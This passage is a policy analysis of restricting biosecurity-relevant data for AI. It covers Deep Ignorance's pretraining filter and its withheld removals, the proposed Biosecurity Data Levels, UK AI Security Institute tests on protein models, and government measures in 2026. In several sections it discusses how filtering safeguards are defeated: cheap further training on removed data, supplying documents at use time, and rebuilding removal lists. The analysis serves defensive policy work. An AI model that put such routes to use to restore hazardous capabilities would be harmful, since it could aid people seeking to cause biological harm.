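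A more accurate filter is therefore better for training, but a list of what it removed is more dangerous to publish. Deep Ignorance removed many harmless documents by mistake, and these would have made the hazardous ones harder to find in a published list, much like the harmless links that LAION deleted on purpose. As developers learn to filter more accurately, they will lose this accidental protection and have a stronger reason to keep their removals private.

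The unfiltered data for Deep Ignorance is public but the filtered data is not, so nobody can identify the removed text by comparing the two. Someone could try to repeat the filtering, because the code is also available. How closely the result matched the original would depend on how much of the finished filter the code release includes. Deep Ignorance does not discuss this possibility in its one-paragraph statement on risks.

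Because the team withheld the cleaned mix, other developers who want to train a model on text without this material have to run a filter themselves. The small laboratories that open corpora are supposed to help are the least able to do so. Outsiders also can't check the removals for mistakes, beyond the dozen or so samples that the team printed. The team did not measure the filter's accuracy on the actual training data, because labelling enough documents would have been too much work.

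In its article on *Deep Ignorance*, EleutherAI complains that companies that report filtering their data don't say how they do it, how much they remove or exactly how it affects their models. *Deep Ignorance* discloses all three and withholds only the selection. This seems a reasonable limit, and it is more cautious than Essential AI's decision to publish topic labels for a whole corpus. It would be easier to defend if an independent group had confidentially checked a sample of the removals.

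### The price of repeating the work

The filtering run took about a day and a half on 80 Nvidia H100 processors, or 2,880 processor-hours. It would cost $5,760 at Ai2's assumed rate of $2 per processor-hour, and under $12,000 at twice that rate. A small company could easily afford this, as could many individuals.

The true cost of a second run might be lower. The 2,880 hours equal about 18 per cent of the time needed to train one of the models, yet Deep Ignorance puts the filter's total computation at only 0.83 per cent of that used for training. The word-list stage runs on ordinary processors, so the expensive ones were probably idle or underused for much of the day and a half.

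The cost of computing is therefore not much of an obstacle to finding the removed documents, so withholding them can't protect them by making the search expensive. But the $5,760 doesn't cover developing a filter that identifies the right documents. About 70 per cent of the project's filtering computation went into preparing examples and training the classifier, and only 30 per cent into running it over the corpus. The human work came earlier, when WMDP's experts chose the papers used to develop both filtering stages.

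Those papers are behind the access form. Without them, a person would have to find their own examples, which is hard for a newcomer. If the form protects anything, it protects this starting point. The form and the unpublished removals should be seen as one safeguard, because anyone who has the papers can train a filter and produce a similar set of removals.

AI models are weakening this obstacle too. For Deep Ignorance, Llama 3.3 drew up the word list and labelled the web documents, which would have taken people months. For WMDP's much smaller forget corpus on computer security, Li, Pan and colleagues had another open-weight model rate passages from public code repositories and kept only the highest-rated ones. In both projects, though, specialists had first defined what the model should look for. The Deep Ignorance team also refined its instructions to Llama by testing them on papers that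 experts had already sorted. Someone without such papers could still have a model sort documents, but would have trouble checking the results.

### Good data as the bottleneck

The Deep Ignorance team is more hopeful about the obstacles attackers face. It accepts that people who can train an open-weight model a little can usually train it a lot more for little extra money, so computing costs do little to protect a filtered model. But it thinks finding good training text may become the main bottleneck. EleutherAI therefore claims only that filtering may resist "data-scarce actors", and does not expect it to withstand an unlimited amount of good data.

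The evidence for the bottleneck is weak. Deep Ignorance says that WMDP's datasets and tests cost over $200,000 and infers that good training text might take tens of thousands of dollars and a lot of expert time. But Li, Pan and colleagues give the $200,000 as the cost of developing the questions and do not price the forget corpus separately. Writing and checking thousands of exam questions takes specialists a long time, and collecting the papers they used is probably much cheaper.

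The team's better argument is that WMDP's papers are a fairly harmless substitute made for research, whereas a collection that would really help someone build a weapon might take rarer expertise to assemble. The team concedes that nobody understands well how the effort put into such a collection relates to its effect on a model.

Deep Ignorance further trained its filtered models on the restricted WMDP papers. The models regained some of the missing ability but remained below the unfiltered model. This is about as close as published research comes to measuring what a sorted collection adds to a model that lacks knowledge of the subject. However, the experiment covered only small models and exam questions, and the team warns that other methods might have recovered more.

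The result gives open-weight developers and corpus publishers a shared interest in keeping good text on filtered subjects hard to collect. Filtering a model's training data, as some developers of genome models have also done, protects the model only while that text stays hard to collect. Each developer who filters therefore makes a sorted collection more useful to someone who wants to reverse the filtering. As in Evo's case, the risk of a forget corpus depends on which models people can train on it.

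### Documents supplied at the time of use

The filtered models did nearly as well as the unfiltered one when given a passage that contained the answer. A user with the right documents can therefore get help from a model that never learned the subject, without training it further. This is another reason to regard the selection of documents as the sensitive product.

EleutherAI sees a possible benefit for companies that keep their weights private, which could train a model without the dual-use material and then let it consult a library of that material only when a trusted user is asking. The Center for AI Safety's *The WMDP Benchmark* page similarly proposes giving approved users, such as virologists, the unrestricted model and everyone else the one that has unlearned the subject. Under either plan, the service would use a sorted collection of hazardous papers, which the company would have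 to guard. Neither plan works for open weights, because users can connect a downloaded model to any library they like.

Deep Ignorance (2025) did not treat documents supplied to a model as a great danger. It argues in a footnote that a model with a search tool is likely to add little, because a person could use the same tool without the model. This is the argument that the information is already public, applied to models. The trial by Zhang and colleagues gives it some support, since novices who received the key paper did about as well without a model as with one.

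O'Brien has since changed his mind. In autumn 2026 he wrote that the footnote had relied too heavily on what chatbots could do in the summer of 2025, which he called a failure to think ahead. He pointed out that he knows how to program and has access to a search tool, yet still gets an enormous amount of help from AI agents that run his experiments around the clock.

He also regretted that the paper presented filtering mainly as a success. He thought it should have stressed that filtering alone is not enough for open-weight models, because people can train them further or give them the removed documents. He worried that companies were treating filtering as a complete solution. In his view, a complete solution would also have to stop a model from reasoning about dangerous material that a user supplies, and nobody yet knows how to do that in a way that survives tampering. He still considers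 filtering worth doing and says that most open-weight developers have barely started.

O'Brien's example comes from programming, where an agent can do the whole job and test the result by itself. It is weaker evidence about biology, where someone still has to do the laboratory work. Active Site's trial found no clear benefit from models in that work, although it used models from summer 2025, and O'Brien now thinks the models of that period misled him.

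The footnote's reasoning depends on the assumption that a person and a model can make equal use of the same documents. That was roughly true of a chatbot summarising a paper for someone who could have read it, but not of an agent that can work through thousands of papers, compare their methods and write software to analyse their data for a user who understands none of them. With such an agent, a collection of 24,453 papers is no longer too large to be useful to that user.

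## Biosecurity Data Levels: restricting data before it is published

WMDP's makers restricted a collection of papers, but anyone could still read the papers themselves. A proposal from February 2026 would control certain laboratory data on viruses before scientists put it online. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026), published in *Science*, sets out the idea. A companion paper, *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026), gives the technical details.

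The proposal is mainly about specialised models trained on biological data, not chatbots. A protein language model, for instance, learns to predict missing parts of a protein's sequence, much as a chatbot learns to predict words. Biologists use such models to design drugs and vaccines, but a model that accurately predicts how viruses behave might also help someone make a more dangerous virus.

The idea grew out of the 50th anniversary of the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists discussed precautions for genetic engineering. More than 100 researchers endorsed an appeal to prevent harmful uses of biological AI, including by controlling access to data. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that these researchers endorsed the new framework, but Bloomfield and colleagues say only that they endorsed the earlier appeal.

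### Five levels of control

The framework sorts data into five Biosecurity Data Levels (BDLs) by how much it could help a model gain dangerous abilities. The name resembles the biosafety levels used for laboratories, but the two scales don't correspond, so work in a level 3 laboratory doesn't necessarily produce BDL-3 data.

| Level | Kind of data | Who gets access | Typical controls |
|---|---|---|---|
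| BDL-0 | Nearly all biological data | Anyone | None required |
| BDL-1 | Sequences and structures from viruses that infect animals, plants or other complex organisms | Registered users | Access logs, limits on bulk downloads |
| BDL-2 | Measured properties of certain animal viruses | Users who have proved their identity | Hardware keys, watermarks |
| BDL-3 | Measured properties of viruses that infect people | Users with approval for a particular project | A secure research environment |
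| BDL-4 | Measurements of variants more dangerous than the natural forms | Users who pass screening in advance | Stricter identity checks, full records of where data came from |

Each level keeps the controls of the one below and adds more. Some of these controls come from computer security. For example, a data provider could plant decoy records that no honest project would need and that trigger an alarm when opened. Bloomfield and colleagues caution that a badly designed decoy could end up in legitimate research.

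At BDL-3 and above, scientists would work in a trusted research environment, a type of secure computer system already used in medicine, for example by OpenSAFELY for English health records. Approved researchers send their code to the data and can take out only results that pass a check. Unlike the reading rooms for chemical-plant scenarios, such a system could let researchers train models on the data, although a model trained on the most hazardous data would have to stay inside.

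Parts of this don't work yet. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to make a watermark survive editing, and that it may be impossible to reliably hide data from the people analysing it. The medical systems also have no track record with large AI training runs, which need far more computing power than most analyses of health records.

### What happened when developers left viruses out

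The proposal is based on the assumption that a model's abilities depend closely on its training data. Early evidence for this came from developers who left out viral data as a precaution. ESM3's developers excluded viral proteins from the training data for the open version of the model, which generates proteins. That version did noticeably worse on tests involving viruses, but its performance on other proteins hardly changed.

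According to *The time window before biological AI spreads* (2026), Evo 2, a successor to the DNA model Evo, learned from about 9 trillion base pairs, the units of DNA, from all domains of life. Its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, including people). The model did poorly on tasks involving human viruses. Some of the companion paper's authors later trained it on sequences from the excluded group, and it became better at predicting other human viruses it had not seen.

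Other researchers see limits to excluding hazardous data from training. Scale Labs' *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models* reports that further training can quickly restore excluded knowledge in some cases, and that a filtered model may still contain useful signals about the subject. Exclusion is also uncommon. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* found safeguards of any kind in only 1.4 per cent of biological models other than large language models.

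### The AI Security Institute's filtered models

No unfiltered Evo 2 exists, so nobody could tell how much of the lost ability had returned. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, avoided this problem in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) by training matching models with and without viral data. They used the design of ESM-2, a popular protein language model, at five sizes from 8 million to 3 billion parameters.

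The team trained every model for the same number of steps on a public collection of protein sequences. Some models received the whole collection. For others, the team removed either all viral proteins and their close relatives or a narrower group, the narrowest being the proteins of viruses that infect people. The team then tested the models on filling in hidden parts of a sequence, ranking mutations by their effect on a protein, and predicting which distant parts of a protein touch when it folds.

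Filtering made models of every size worse at filling in viral sequences. It clearly harmed the ranking of viral mutations only in the two largest models, mainly because the smaller ones ranked them poorly even without filtering. The table shows how much the ranking scores improved from the smallest model to the largest. A score of 1 means perfect agreement with laboratory measurements, and 0 means no relation.

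| Proteins tested | Improvement without a filter | Improvement with viral proteins removed |
|---|---|---|
| Viral | 0.196 | 0.071 |
| Other | 0.232 | 0.231 |

With viral proteins removed from the training data, making the model larger produced only about 36 per cent of the usual improvement on viruses (plausible range 13 to 60 per cent), but nearly all of the usual improvement on everything else.

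The effect of filtering varied a lot between virus families, which the averages don't show. Among the families with enough test sequences to judge, one accounted for about three quarters of the largest model's decline at filling in sequences. The unfiltered models had learned that family best. For some other families, filtering made almost no difference to the ranking of mutations.

A broad filter was also less efficient than a narrow one. In the 650-million-parameter model, filtering out all viral proteins and their relatives removed about forty times as many entries as filtering out only those of human viruses, but reduced performance on viral sequences only about 1.6 times as much. The text filters in the Deep Ignorance project showed a similar pattern.

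Further training on the removed proteins undid the protection, restoring almost all the lost performance for less than $80 in processor time, even for the largest models. The cost rose with model size, so it might become a serious obstacle for much larger models. *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (AI Security Institute, 2026) calls filtering "effective and selective, but not necessarily durable". It also notes that developers have sometimes cited filtering as a reason they can safely release a model's weights. That reason is weak if anyone can download the missing data for free.

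These results come from one model design, which performs worse on viral proteins than some other designs, and the team had the resources to train each version only once. Maiwald and colleagues measured how well the model predicts viral proteins, and they say that nobody has yet established how such scores relate to the ability to cause harm.

### New data only

The $80 doesn't include the cost of finding suitable sequences. Maiwald and colleagues considered leaving it out reasonable for proteins, because most of the relevant data is public. They conclude that filtering may need support from controls on the models or on the data. They call their results encouraging for data controls, because their models needed examples from a particular virus family to do well on that family and did not readily generalize from others. Maiwald and a coauthor, Crook, also helped write the companion paper on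 BDLs, so this endorsement is not independent.

However, BDLs could not have kept back the sequences in the study, because the companion paper proposes to govern only data that is "newly created (rather than preexisting)". This limit concedes much to the already-public argument. Jassi Pannu of Johns Hopkins, a leading author of the proposal, told Axios that legitimate researchers should have access to sensitive data, but that nobody should post it where downloaders can't be tracked.

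The concession matters most at BDL-1. Public databases already hold large numbers of viral sequences that anyone can copy, and restricting new sequences would leave those available. A new sequence could still matter if it came from a virus unlike those already in the databases.

There may be more left to protect at the higher levels. Jaime Yassif of NTI, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, recommends managing access to the very large datasets that laboratories will generate in the coming years and that developers will use to train more powerful models than today's.

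If a regulator restricts a harmless dataset before publication, it can correct the mistake by releasing the data a year later, though this delays research by a year. It can't take back a dangerous dataset that has already been published. Bloomfield and colleagues ask governments to reassess the restrictions regularly, but in practice such reviews can only loosen the limits on existing data, so any tighter limits would apply only to future data.

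### Why measurements differ from web prose

A laboratory might read the DNA of 5,000 queen bees and record how well each queen's colony resists mites. If a curator matches the DNA to the records by colony, a model can learn which genetic differences tend to accompany resistance, and then predict resistance for queens that nobody has tested. It could not learn this from the DNA or the records alone.

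Matching the two files adds information that neither contained. It also takes skill, because the curator must check that the colony numbers agree, that everyone counted mites in the same way and that the effect of a dry summer in one region isn't mistaken for a genetic one. *Aligning innovation and security in AI-enabled biotechnology* describes such standardisation as an inherent challenge in biology, because living things and experiments vary so much.

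Matching different kinds of data can make them more useful, and the BDL framework reflects this. Viral sequences alone belong to BDL-1, but sequences with notes on how the virus behaves can reach BDL-2 or higher. The aggregation argument is stronger here than for a web corpus. A beekeeping manual is useful by itself, but a model can't learn the link between genes and resistance from only one of the laboratory's two files.

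Measurements are also much harder to replace than prose. Many pages explain in different words how to stop a swarm, so deleting one achieves little. Nobody could reconstruct the mite data from those pages, and collecting the records again would mean keeping thousands of colonies. Until the laboratory publishes, it controls the only copy, much as the FBI controlled its rap sheets. Bloomfield and colleagues similarly argue that data is a good place to intervene because computing and programming skill are becoming widely available, while producing biological data still takes money and expertise.

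But the levels where this argument is strongest have the least evidence behind them. The results for ESM3, Evo 2 and the institute's models all come from leaving out sequences, which are mostly BDL-1 data. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that they are assuming measured properties matter more for dangerous abilities. They also mention several models that predict viral fitness from sequences alone, and write that the framework will need revision if models can learn enough that way. A fairer test would train matching models with and without the measurements, as Maiwald's team did for sequences.

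The rules might also miss some curators. Under the proposal, a study's lead scientist would classify the data before collecting it. Someone who matched old public sequences with old public measurements would not collect anything, so it is unclear whether the result would count as newly created data. The 2005 federal mapping guidelines, by contrast, explicitly covered derived data.

### Outbreaks, delays and reach

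Stephen Turner, of the University of Virginia, admires the proposal but asks how it would have worked in January 2020. In *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), Turner recalls that scientists openly shared the genome of the new virus on 10 January, before most governments began an emergency response. Within weeks, laboratories around the world were measuring how the virus behaved, and Moderna and BioNTech used such data to choose vaccine candidates. Turner thinks much of this data might have fallen under BDL-3 or even BDL-4.

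The proposal includes an exception for outbreaks. The *Science* article recommends expert panels that could lift restrictions, and the companion paper says policymakers should remove them for a pathogen that is causing "a significant and ongoing disease outbreak". Turner replies that the exception would be hardest to use when it was most needed. In January 2020 nobody knew how far SARS-CoV-2 would spread, and a panel might not have met.

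This is a real gap, since an outbreak usually becomes "significant" only after the weeks in which early data is most useful. Vaccine makers could have applied for access to the restricted data, but even a short delay could have cost lives. Turner wants an exception that works quickly, without waiting for a committee to deliberate. For example, a rule could lift the restrictions automatically when health authorities report an unexplained cluster of cases. It would sometimes release sensitive data because of a false alarm, and nobody could undo the release.

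Slow committees are also a problem outside emergencies. The companion paper reports that scientists can wait months for the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) to decide on requests for human genetic data, and have little chance to appeal. It proposes that Congress create an independent Pathogen Data Board to write rules specific enough that two committees would classify the same dataset alike. Researchers would get a decision by a guaranteed date and could appeal to a neutral body. The rules would also bind privately funded laboratories, and Congress would pay for a secure computing platform so that small groups could comply.

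As written, these provisions answer the complaint about delay fairly well, but they do little about the effect on scientists' careers. In *Tiered Access for AIxBio Governance* (2026), Turner points out that universities promote scientists partly for sharing their work openly, and that it took years to persuade promotion committees to value open software. Turner is discussing controls on biological AI tools, but a scientist who requires others to apply for access to a dataset would face the same difficulty.

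How much data the rules need to cover is also unsettled. Yassif calls it an open question whether controls on data about human pathogens would be enough or whether governments would have to include much more. Bloomfield, Pannu and their co-authors favour narrow controls so that most research is unaffected. But in the institute's experiments, removing data on only some virus families had little effect on performance on the others, so narrow controls would probably leave a model's ability with uncovered viruses intact.

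Restricting data would also make some models harder to judge from outside. *The time window before biological AI spreads* warns that when a dataset is proprietary or under state control, outsiders can't easily evaluate what a model trained on it might do. Admitting independent testers as well as developers to a trusted research environment would reduce this problem for data inside the system.

According to the companion paper, the framework can work in the long run only if every country with major biological laboratories adopts similar rules. American rules alone could still achieve something. On the *Lawfare* podcast *Scaling Laws*, Rozenshtein, Pannu and Bloomfield (2026) discuss the importance of American leadership, given that American laboratories generate most of the data in the upper levels. No country has that advantage with web corpora.

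### Government action by late 2026

No government appears to have adopted BDLs by early December 2026. The nearest American measure, the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026), restricts experiments. On 20 July it prohibited federal funding for the research it defines as most dangerous. Infection Control Today's *Experts Question New Gain-of-Function Policy* (2026) reports that the policy was due to take effect in mid-November and that some specialists feared it would leave the country less prepared for outbreaks.

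According to the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence and Biosecurity Issues*, the policy covers plans to create or modify a dangerous organism in the laboratory based on computer research. It does not ban funding for biological research that uses AI. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) reports that officials will instead convene a group from several agencies to monitor developments. The group could recommend controls on data, but monitoring would not itself restrict access to data.

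Bloomfield and colleagues suggested that NIH could write the first data rules itself if Congress was slow, as it did with its guidelines for genetic engineering in the 1970s. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes replacing those guidelines with a new policy, and the public had until 19 October to respond. The notice describes a policy on biohazards in research, with a larger role for the committees that oversee laboratory safety.

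In *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab* (2026), the Cabinet Office announced up to £300 million in government funding and company commitments for a laboratory that will use AI to strengthen Britain's resilience to biological threats. The announcement came on 24 October, two days before the AI Security Institute published its results on filtering.
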